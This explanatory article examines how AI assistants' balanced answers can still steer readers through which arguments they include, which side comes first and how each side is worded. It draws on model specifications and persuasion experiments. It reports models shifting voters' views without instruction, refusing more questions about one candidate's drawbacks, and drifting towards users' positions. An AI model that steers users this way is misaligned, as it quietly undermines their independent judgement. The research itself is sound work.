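# How balanced AI answers can still influence readers through selection, order and emphasis

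## What does an assistant still decide when it presents several views?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that writes replies to whatever a person types. People ask these programs practical questions, but also moral and political ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal or whether the government should raise taxes on the rich. On a contested question, the assistant often gives a balanced answer, which sets out two or more views without endorsing one.

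An assistant that presents several views leaves the conclusion to the reader, but it still decides which arguments to include, which side comes first and how many words each side gets. Because of these choices, two replies that present the same two views and endorse neither can still make different sides look stronger.

### Why assistants give balanced answers

Developers train assistants to answer this way on purpose. Several companies publish a model specification, a document on how their models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant to give context on moral questions, such as the legality of euthanasia, but generally not to take a stance. OpenAI reasons that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant exists to help humanity, not to shape it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) also ties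 this default to intellectual freedom, stating that the model should engage with sensitive questions without promoting an agenda.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, adds that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards one opinion could affect society far more than if a single person did the same.

AI companies also face outside pressure to avoid political bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) describes American politicians of both parties calling for proof that models are unbiased, and a July 2025 executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to rule out unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and require neutral terminology.

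Balance is a default only for contested questions. OpenAI wants its assistant to say plainly that the Earth is not flat and that slavery is wrong, and a user who asks for a one-sided essay should generally get one. Critics use the term "false balance" for answers that give opposing positions similar weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

### Selection, ordering and emphasis

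An assistant giving a balanced answer still makes choices about selection, order and emphasis. Selection means choosing which views, arguments and facts to include. On taxing the wealthy, an assistant might describe only supporters and opponents, or it might add people who would rather close loopholes than raise rates. It might include or omit an estimate of the revenue.

Ordering is the sequence in which the views or arguments appear. Emphasis is how much space each included view gets, how strongly it is argued and how confidently it is worded. Space is easy to measure. Strength depends on whether the assistant gives a view's best argument or a weaker one. Confidence shows in small choices, such as writing "can" instead of "might", or making a claim in the assistant's own voice instead of attributing it to one side.

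An assistant that presents two sides with the same number of arguments can still have thousands of possible answers to choose from. Suppose each side has five arguments worth making and the answer has room for three from each. There are ten ways to pick three arguments from five, so there are 100 ways to choose for both sides. Either side can go first, which makes 200. Each side's three arguments can appear in six different orders, which brings the total to 200 × 6 × 6 = 7,200 answers, before any choice of wording.

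Residual steering is a push towards one view that remains in a balanced answer because of its selection, order or emphasis. It need not be intentional. A model may put supporters of a proposal first only because the user's question named the proposal, or leave out an argument because it was rare in its training text.

Residual steering is easily confused with two more familiar faults, stating an opinion and refusing to answer, and the tax question helps to separate them. An assistant that replies "yes, taxes should go up" has stated an opinion, which a balanced answer by definition does not contain. If it declines to discuss taxes, the reader learns nothing about either side. OpenAI treats refusal on polarising topics as an agenda in itself, because it holds that silence endorses the status quo.

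A sycophantic assistant shifts its replies towards what the user seems to believe, so a user who resents billionaires and a user who resents the tax office would get opposite replies. The steering that remains in a balanced answer can push everyone in the same direction, so its effects, if it has any, need not cancel out across a large population.

Lying is the hardest of these to separate from residual steering. Inventing a revenue figure is plainly a lie, and OpenAI also counts "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Under that definition, leaving out such a fact by design is a lie, but leaving it out through a habit of training is residual steering. A reader who has only the text cannot tell which happened. Anthropic looks instead at the impression that results, and includes selective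 emphasis and deceptive framing among the methods Claude must never use to create a false one. But a tilted answer about taxes may create no false belief and only lead the reader to give one consideration more weight than before.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar division, scoring five kinds of bias separately: the model voicing political opinions as its own, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, refusing without good reason, and "asymmetric coverage", where a reply emphasises one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate. Asymmetric coverage is the closest of the five to residual steering, but its definition covers only selection and emphasis and does not mention order.

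### A worked example: taxes on the wealthy

OpenAI's Model Spec includes short sample replies, some marked as compliant and others as violations. One compliant reply answers "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" It has 135 words, with three sentences in favour, three against, and a closing line.

| Sentence | Words | Claim, in paraphrase | Whose claim | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
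| 1, in favour | 17 | The tax raises significant revenue for public services | The assistant's | "can" |
| 2, in favour | 20 | Governments that spend the money well improve citizens' lives, particularly on lower incomes | The assistant's | "can" |
| 3, in favour | 17 | The tax is fair, because richer people are better able to contribute | "Some proponents" | "believe" |
| 4, against | 11 | The tax has unintended economic consequences | The assistant's | "may" |
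| 5, against | 18 | Investment, growth and innovation suffer | "Opponents" | "suggest", "could" |
| 6, against | 35 | Wealth moves abroad and the domestic economy suffers | The assistant's | "may", "potentially" |
| 7, closing | 17 | Tax rates involve a balance of revenue, economic impact, fairness and efficiency | The assistant's | none |

The case in favour comes first, and the case against follows a "however", as a reply to something the reader has already taken in. But length favours the case against, which has 64 words to the other side's 54.

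The larger difference is in the kinds of argument. The reply includes a practical and a moral argument for supporters but only economic arguments for opponents. Many people oppose such taxes on moral grounds, believing that people are entitled to what they have earned or that the law should not single out a minority for higher rates. A reader who suspects that the economic risks are small has no opposing argument left to consider, while a reader who doubts the revenue claims still has the fairness argument. The reply also describes the benefits as going to citizens on lower incomes, but describes the harms only as effects on investment, growth and "the domestic economy", without mentioning people who might lose their jobs.

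The assistant gives each side two sentences in its own voice and one credited to a camp, but the credited claims differ in kind. In the case for the tax, it states the practical claims itself and credits only the moral claim to "some proponents". In the case against, it credits the central claim, that the tax would hold back growth, to "opponents". The case for the tax also uses "can" twice, while the case against uses "may", "could" and "potentially".

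Another answer could present the same two views and endorse neither. Each sentence could have as many words as the matching sentence in OpenAI's reply, with the hedges and attributions in the same places.

> Raising taxes on the wealthy can reduce investment in new businesses, slow economic growth and discourage risk-taking. When capital moves to countries with lower rates, workers at home can lose out, particularly those on lower incomes. Some opponents also believe these taxes are unfair, as people have a right to keep what they earn. However, higher taxes on the wealthy may bring in more revenue. Proponents suggest that the money could support healthcare, improve schools, or pay for repairs to roads and bridges. It may also help governments borrow less or expand public programmes for lower-income households, leading to less poverty, better health and potentially a stronger domestic economy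 over time. Setting tax rates involves balancing economic impact, revenue, and social values about efficiency and fairness.

The reversed version puts the opponents' case first and gives only them an argument from fairness. The people on lower incomes in its opening paragraph are workers who lose out. The assistant now makes the growth claim in its own voice, with "can". The supporters' case is about money and is mostly hedged with "may" and "could". Either answer would satisfy a rule that required only the presentation of both sides. OpenAI's note explaining why its own reply complies, "Acknowledges benefits of increased taxes while presenting counterarguments about economic impact", is also true of the reversed version.

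OpenAI's actual rules go beyond presenting two sides and call for, among other things, the strongest arguments for each position. By that standard both versions arguably fall short, since each leaves out one side's moral case. The company's own sample on affirmative action does better. It attributes both views to the people who hold them and gives a moral argument for each, in 19 words for proponents and 22 for critics. It still opens with the proponents, as does the tax reply, and a sample on whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder opens with adoption. Each answer starts with the option that the question names first, which suggests that users may set the order without knowing it.

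OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec's examples are meant to make a key distinction clear, not to simulate a full realistic conversation. The tax reply shows the difference between a two-sided reply and a sermon, so it would be unfair to read it as OpenAI's idea of perfect neutrality. The company also describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, so the reply is not a record of what ChatGPT tells people who ask about taxes. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the tax reply, though both refer to small edits that they do not list.

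### Tilt in a text and effect on a reader

Whether OpenAI's tax reply leans towards supporters or opponents depends on the measure. Opponents get more words, but supporters get a wider range of arguments and more confident verbs. The order favours supporters if readers give more weight to what they read first (a primacy effect) and opponents if they give more weight to what they read last (a recency effect).

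Tilt therefore has to be defined against a stated standard. A text has a tilt when its arrangement favours one side by that standard, whether or not it moves any reader. Anyone can check for tilt with the text and the standard alone, as in the word counts above, but there is no agreement on which standard to use. Anthropic acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Its own aim, stated in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is for Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Word counts perhaps measure part of the depth, but they measure very little of the quality.

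Counting cannot establish that a reply changes what readers think or do. The pair of tax answers shows that a two-sided reply has room for influence, but not that either version has ever changed anyone's mind. To find out, a researcher would have to give OpenAI's reply to a randomly chosen half of a group and the reversed reply to the other half, then ask everyone the same question about taxes. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in everything except the text they read, so any difference in their opinions beyond what chance would produce comes from the arrangement.

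An answer's slant doesn't reliably predict its effect on readers. Someone who made up their mind about taxes years ago may read even a very lopsided answer without changing their view, and someone who notices the slant may react against it. An answer that gives each side equal words, equal numbers of arguments and matching verbs can still change opinions because readers remember the side they read last. An argument from fairness may also persuade one person and not another, and an average effect close to zero can hide shifts in opposite directions. A small average effect matters more for an assistant than for a pamphlet because an assistant can reach many more people. If an arrangement shifted opinion by one percentage point, that would be ten thousand people in every million who read it.

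Experiments of this kind can compare one arrangement with another, or with no answer at all, but not with an answer that has no arrangement, because no such answer exists. If the two halves of the group ended up three points apart on taxes, the researcher would know that the arrangement mattered but not which half, if either, had read the neutral version.

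## Does it matter which views and facts are included?

An answer can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a city proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and a resident thinks it as likely to do good as harm. There are four relevant facts, each independent of the others. Two are favourable and each doubles the odds that the charge does good, while two are unfavourable and each halves those odds. A resident who reads all four still ends up at even odds. If the answer leaves out one unfavourable fact, the odds become 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, and the resident puts the chance of a good outcome at 67%. If it leaves out both, the odds are 4 to 1 and the chance is 80%.

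A resident who knew about the missing facts could allow for them, but nothing in the answer shows that any are missing. Covering both sides may even make the omission harder to suspect, because someone who sees one unfavourable fact next to two favourable ones could reasonably assume that the assistant looked for objections and found only one.

Communication researchers call two versions of this influence agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting affects which issues people regard as important. A newspaper that covers crime every day may lead its readers to think that crime is the country's main problem, even if it recommends no policy on it. Framing makes some considerations within a single issue more prominent, so that readers judge the issue by them. One answer might discuss the congestion charge only as a way to cut traffic, and another only as a cost to people who cannot afford to live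 near their work. OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy frames the issue through selection, because it attributes a fairness argument to supporters but none to opponents.

### One-sided and two-sided messages

Psychologists have studied the choice of whether to mention the other side. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its own position. A two-sided message also includes opposing arguments, and it is called "refutational" if it answers them and "nonrefutational" if it only mentions them.

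Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis pooled 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, that compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which include opposing arguments. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarises it for a general audience. On topics other than consumer advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were significantly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and audiences found them more credible. Two-sided messages that didn't refute the opposing arguments were significantly less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis had found the same pattern.

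These studies tested messages written to persuade. A balanced answer isn't one, but the case it presents for each side resembles one. If the assistant mentions a good objection to one side's case and leaves it unanswered, that case becomes less persuasive than if the objection were omitted. The assistant can also choose which replies to objections to include. An answer might report that critics expect a congestion charge to hurt shops, then add that shops in other cities recovered, while leaving every argument for the charge unanswered. It would still present two views and endorse neither, but it would have the structure that O'Keefe found most persuasive.

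The average differences are small, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to present one side or two. They found statistically significant differences between forms of message, but concluded that it matters little which form a persuader picks. This is good evidence against expecting large effects from format alone, but weaker evidence about omitting a particular fact, which can be trivial or decisive. A patient reading a two-sided account of an operation will care a great deal whether it includes the death rate.

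### What happened when people talked to slanted models

More recent experiments let people question a chatbot and then make a political choice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a since-replaced OpenAI model. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Hidden instructions gave the liberal and conservative versions their slant, and participants learned of it only at the end. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

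In one task, participants rated their support for an obscure topic on a seven-point scale, asked the chatbot about it and then rated their support again. Two of the topics, covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage) and unilateral foreign policy, usually appeal to conservatives. Two others, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on wildlife trade), usually appeal to liberals.

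On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved towards the conservative position, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral version. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (regression coefficient 0.98). The liberal version moved both Democrats (−0.85) and Republicans (−0.79) the other way. The conservative version had no detectable effect on Republicans, perhaps because most already held that position. On the liberal topics, the conservative version reduced support in both parties (1.44 and 1.42, or roughly four times the odds).

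On those liberal topics, the liberal version shifted opinions no more than the neutral one, because the neutral version had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The neutral version had no instruction to favour a side, and 80.7% of participants' opening questions simply asked what the topic was. Its choice of facts could still have steered people. But Fisher and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so the shift could equally have come from people learning what an unfamiliar law does and liking it.

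In the other task, participants played a city mayor who divides money between four areas. They proposed a budget, got feedback from the chatbot, asked questions and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people who talked to a model with the opposite political leaning.

| Budget area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
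|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are changes from each group's own starting budget. Compared with the neutral version, the shifts that clearly stood out were in education and veteran services among Democrats, and in education and public safety among Republicans.

Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to label how the models argued in every budget conversation. Human checks of 5% of the labels found them about 95% accurate. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They differed clearly in which considerations they stressed. The conservative version talked more about security and defence and about health and safety, with phrases such as "the safety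 of our citizens". The liberal version stressed economic considerations and either fairness and equality or health and safety; the paper is inconsistent about which.

This fits the idea that selection causes much of the influence, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the considerations were not randomised separately from the slant. The biased versions were instructed to favour a side, and 48% of participants in the budget task asked the chatbot for its opinion, so many of them probably received a recommendation along with the selected reasons.

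About 54% of the people who talked to a biased version recognised the bias, but their views shifted about as much as those of people who did not. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from people who miss it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides a better test, an experiment in which some participants were warned beforehand that the AI might lean progressive or conservative. It found that the warnings made the AI less persuasive. If warnings do help people resist, balanced answers are a problem because they give people no obvious reason to be on guard.

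### Shifts without any instruction to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) did not tell the models to take a side. Before involving any voters, they asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected candidates in the 2024 presidential election, on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of those about Trump's. They refused 15.8% of questions about the positive effects of Biden's policies and 21.0% of those about Trump's. A voter who asked for the good and bad effects of both men's policies would have collected more of Trump's drawbacks than of Biden's, even though each refusal may look cautious on its own. The replies also differed in length and tone, which are matters of emphasis.

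Potter and colleagues then recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political topics. Before and after the task, each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Trump. Among those who talked to a model, the average share for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead over Trump in the number of people leaning his way grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Neutral voters moved from 50 to 54.2, and Trump supporters from 8.1 to 10.6. Biden supporters, who had little room to rise, stayed at 93.1.

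Comparing voters with the writing group separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of merely thinking about politics. Voters ended 2.3 points closer to Biden than that group after talking to GPT-4, 1.7 points after Claude 3 and 1.5 points after Llama 3. The differences between the models are within the margin of error, but when the researchers scored the conversations for political lean, Llama 3's text favoured Biden most and GPT-4's least. An openly partisan tone evidently wasn't necessary to move voters. Some Trump supporters reacted against such a tone and came away more firmly for Trump, while one participant praised the AI's criticisms of Biden's record and added that it "wasn't biased".

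The conversations also show possible signs of agenda-setting. Llama 3 concentrated on climate change, health care and the response to pandemics, but not on immigration or inflation, two of Trump's main campaign themes. Potter and colleagues say their design cannot identify which feature of the conversations caused the shift, so it is unknown whether this choice of topics influenced anyone.

### Newer models, and a missing effect

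A larger experiment with more recent models found no such shift. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a paper since revised to cover models from 2026, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans about policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with one kind of model or to no conversation. Some models were told to argue for one side, others discussed the topic naturally, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to present both sides. Participants then chose to support or oppose the proposal.

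Models instructed to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points more than models that talked naturally. The natural conversations had almost no effect (an estimated −0.2 points), even though the researchers had picked the models that leaned furthest left or right on each topic. The margin of error excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided, before collecting the data, to count as meaningful.

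The both-sides conversations are the closest these experiments come to testing a balanced answer. Participants who had one were about as likely to choose the conservative position as participants who had no conversation. The odds ratio was 1.03 (90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27), where 1 means no difference. For a person who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing the conservative position, that interval corresponds to a chance between about 46% and 56%. So the result rules out a large average shift but not one of a few points, which is as much as Potter and colleagues found on a different scale.

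It would be tempting to conclude that assistants have become more even-handed since 2024. Aldahoul and colleagues' own text analysis suggests otherwise. They put questions from real ChatGPT conversations about politics to five newer models and had three AI judges classify the replies. All five leaned more liberal, on balance, than the original replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Other differences between the experiments could explain the missing effect:

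- Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few people had thought about, while most Americans already have a view on guns and immigration.
- Potter and colleagues used a 100-point scale, which can register a move from 60 to 57. A choice between support and opposition cannot.
- Three minutes is a short conversation, and in 391 cases the participant let the time run out without sending a message. Leaving those cases out changed the results little.

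Unfamiliar topics seem the most worrying case, because a reader with no prior knowledge cannot fill in what an answer leaves out. Fisher and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but none of these studies compared familiar and unfamiliar topics under the same conditions.

None of these studies varied selection alone. The treatments combined opinions, selected facts and wording, except in Aldahoul and colleagues' both-sides condition, which compared one style of balanced conversation with none. Isolating the effect of selection would require comparing two balanced answers that differ only in whether they include a particular argument.

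Even a clear shift in opinion would not prove steering, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to tell steering from learning by comparing opinion changes after a chat with those in earlier Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public study balanced briefing material, discuss it and answer the same questions before and after. A chatbot that moves people in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll is at least not obviously misleading them. However, the comparison relies on the poll's organisers having chosen well which views and facts to include in the briefing material.

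### Where an assistant's selection comes from

What an assistant includes in each answer depends on its training, any documents it reads while answering and the user's question, not on an editor's decisions.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. An argument that appears often and in many forms in that text is more likely to come up in an answer than one that appears rarely, whatever its merits. Developers then train this "base model" further, using examples and human ratings, until it behaves like an assistant. This later stage seems to affect political lean a great deal. Aldahoul and colleagues gave survey questions on policy to three base models and their assistant versions. On a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), the assistant version scored further left than its base model by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5, 2.9 points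 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 point for Llama 3.1. Potter and colleagues found a similar shift when they had models vote 100 times in a simulated election. The base version of Mixtral chose Biden 47 times, and the assistant version chose him all 100 times.

Both tests measure which side a model picks when forced to choose. They don't show which arguments it includes when it takes no side, although the two are probably related.

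Many assistants also search the web and write their answers from what they find, so the choice of documents helps determine which views and facts are included. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how far supplied arguments sway a model. They took 107 disputed issues and about a thousand human-written arguments from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked each model to choose between two positions under four conditions: no arguments, equal numbers for both sides, three for one side and one for the other, and arguments for one side only. They worded the questions neutrally and shuffled the order of the arguments.

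Their "open-mindedness" score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how readily a model reverses its usual position. For each reversal, the researchers multiply the size of the change by 3 if the arguments were balanced, by 2 if they were split 3 to 1, and by 1 if they all came from one side. They then add the results, divide by 9, the highest possible total, and multiply by 100. For example, if a model favours a proposal 67% of the time without arguments and 14% of the time with three arguments against and one in favour, that reversal adds 0.53 × 2 ÷ 9 × 100, or about 12 points, to its score for that issue. To save money, the researchers tested four of the models only on the ten issues where the other five disagreed most.

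| Model | All 107 issues | Ten most disputed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | not tested | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.19 | 6.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Grok 3 mini | not tested | 5.67 |

The scores are low partly because they count only full reversals, and answers on single issues could still change by a large amount. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. With three arguments against and one in favour, it opposed removal 59.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance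 law, unfavourably after reading only criticisms of it. Adding one argument in the law's favour cut the share of unfavourable answers to 6.7%. Developers have since replaced all nine models.

Supplied arguments could also change whether a model answered at all. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when given no arguments, but stopped declining when given some, even balanced ones. Triedman and Shmatikov recorded only the side that each model chose, so they did not test what a balanced answer written from the same documents would contain. But if a model reads three arguments against a policy and one in favour, its summary seems likely to contain less in favour.

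Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found weaker effects when models were free to stay neutral. He wrote questions on 30 historical, political and religious topics, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for a single viewpoint. He asked each question 50 times and recorded the most common type of response. "Neutral" covered both refusals and answers that gave both viewpoints. The table shows the number of topics, out of 30, on which a model that had been neutral or opposed switched to the viewpoint the arguments supported. In the "paragraph" version, the model read the arguments much as it would read a web page. In the "dialogue" version, the prompt made it appear that the model had already agreed with each argument in turn.

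| Model | Yes/no question, paragraph | Yes/no question, dialogue | Agree/disagree question, paragraph | Agree/disagree question, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 14 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

In most cases the models kept their original response. When they changed it, the content of the arguments seems to have mattered, because substituting arguments from an unrelated question consistently reduced agreement. The result most relevant to balanced answers is for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It was neutral on 17 of the 30 topics when asked a yes/no question without arguments, but on only 7 after it read a paragraph of one-sided arguments.

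The user's wording can affect whether a model responds neutrally, even when nobody supplies any arguments. When asked whether it agreed or disagreed with a viewpoint, gpt-oss-120b was neutral on 10 of 30 topics and disagreed on 19. When asked to confirm the same viewpoint with a yes or no, as in "This is bad. Right?", it was neutral on all 30.

Users also influence selection as a conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either read a fixed statement or debated one of 50 controversial topics with a chatbot that took a position. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs, and it moved further when the chatbot had personal information about them. The changes most often followed a personal story. Someone who mentions a relative's struggling shop before asking for both sides of the congestion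 charge may therefore get different arguments than someone who mentions a child's asthma.

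## Does it matter which side comes first?

After choosing its arguments, an assistant still has to present one side first. Which position helps a side more depends on whether readers are influenced more by what they read first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect).

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether the side presented first or last has more influence. In 1925 F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" after finding that the arguments people encountered first had the most influence on their final opinions. Carl Hovland and his colleagues examined the question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy effects, others found recency effects and some found neither, so later researchers tried to work out when each effect appears.

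### Delay, attention and judging along the way

The effect of order depends partly on time, as Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in a 1959 experiment. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited a court transcript from a claim for damages over a defective vaporiser. They put everything that supported the plaintiff in one block and everything that supported the other side in another, then varied the delays.

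| Delay between the two sides | Delay before the judgement | Side that did better |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The side people heard first |
| One week | None | The side people heard last |

When a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more of the side they had just heard, which seems to explain the recency effect. The primacy effect is harder to explain. One hypothesis from the same period was that learning the first message interferes with learning the second, though this might only become visible once memory of both has faded.

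A balanced answer is most like the trials with no delay between the sides, because the reader takes in both within a minute or so. If the result also holds for AI answers, the order of the tax reply should make no difference to someone who answers a survey question straight after reading it, but it should help the supporters, who come first, if that person votes on the tax a week later. However, Miller and Campbell's blocks of testimony were long and OpenAI's reply is short, so readers may have much less to forget or confuse.

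The effect of order also depends on how much people think about the material. *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Wegener, 1994) reports two experiments that varied the order of two opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to participants. The first message had more influence on participants' final judgement when the situation encouraged them to think a lot about the messages, and the second had more influence when it didn't. A plausible reason is that people who think carefully about the first message form an opinion that helps them resist the second, while people who pay little attention are swayed by the most recent message.

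*Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* found a similar pattern in three consumer experiments. People judged a product from a strong and a weak sign of its quality. They thought better of it when the strong sign came first, but distracting them reversed the result.

The same answer could therefore push different readers in opposite directions. A business owner who reads the tax reply closely might become more favourable to the tax because the supporters' arguments came first, while someone who skims it might become less favourable because the opponents' arguments came last.

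The effect of order also seems to depend on whether people judge each side as they go. In a model Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992, each new piece of evidence moves a belief further when there is more room to move in that direction. Suppose a reader's support for a tax is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An argument in favour moves it half of the remaining distance to 100, and an equally strong argument against halves it. If the argument in favour comes first, support rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If the argument against comes first, support falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. The final answers are 25 points apart, and each favours the side that came last. For a reader who waits until the end to make a single judgement, the model tends to predict a primacy effect instead, in which the first side has more influence.

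*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments, with 1,124 participants in total, on how making judgments while reading affects people's conclusions. The participants believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. They read one text about individual studies that support homeopathy and another about the scientific consensus that it is no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Those who read about the supportive studies first were more likely to say at the end that homeopathy doesn't work than those who read about the consensus first, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. This is a recency effect, but the researchers attributed it to consistency, because people who had just called the research trustworthy found it awkward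 to reject the consensus based on it.

The third experiment repeated the comparison with and without the rating in the middle. With the rating, the gap was 18 points. Without it, the gap was 3 points in the other direction, which is no more than chance would produce. Each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points. The two texts were also unequal by design, since one reported a scientific consensus and the other exceptions to it.

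This experiment is closer to reading a balanced answer than most of the older research, because people read both sides in one sitting and the researchers changed only the order. Someone who reads a single reply from an assistant normally forms an opinion once, at the end, and the order made no detectable difference when participants did the same. A longer conversation may work differently. A user who asks for the case for a tax, replies that it sounds convincing and then asks for the case against has judged along the way, as the participants who gave ratings did.

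### Ballots

Order can affect people's choices outside the laboratory, including how they vote. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1992 elections in Ohio, where the order of candidates' names varied between precincts. They found order effects in 48% of 118 races. Nearly all of these effects favoured the candidate listed first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The effects were stronger when the ballot didn't show party affiliations, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running.

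*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai, 2008) uses stronger evidence, because California sets the order of names on the ballot by drawing letters of the alphabet in a lottery. In statewide general elections from 1978 to 2002, being listed first significantly affected only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where the candidates usually belong to the same party and voters can't use the party label to choose between them, every type of candidate gained from being first.

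In both states, order mattered most when voters had little other information. If balanced answers work the same way, order should matter less for a question like abortion than for a local planning rule the reader has never heard of. However, a ballot lists names without arguments, and a voter who picks the first acceptable name is saving effort and may not have been persuaded of anything.

### Search rankings

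The largest reported order effects come from search engines. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The bias could also be disguised so well that people showed no awareness of it. The study consisted of five randomised experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India, according to the same group's *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*.

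*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports a replication that used the 2015 British election, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. The researchers recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries across three experiments. Participants read short neutral biographies, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and then answered the same question again.

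Everyone could see the same 30 search results, 15 favouring each candidate, spread over five pages. Independent raters had scored each web page from −5 (favours Cameron) to +5 (favours Miliband). One group saw the results ordered from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, a second group saw the reverse order, and a neutral group saw results that alternated between the two candidates. The number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured by the ranking rose by 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the original experiment.

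That 39% is a relative increase. If 50 out of 100 people supported a candidate before the search, about 70 would support him afterwards. This gain of roughly 20 percentage points is still many times the effect of being listed first on a ballot.

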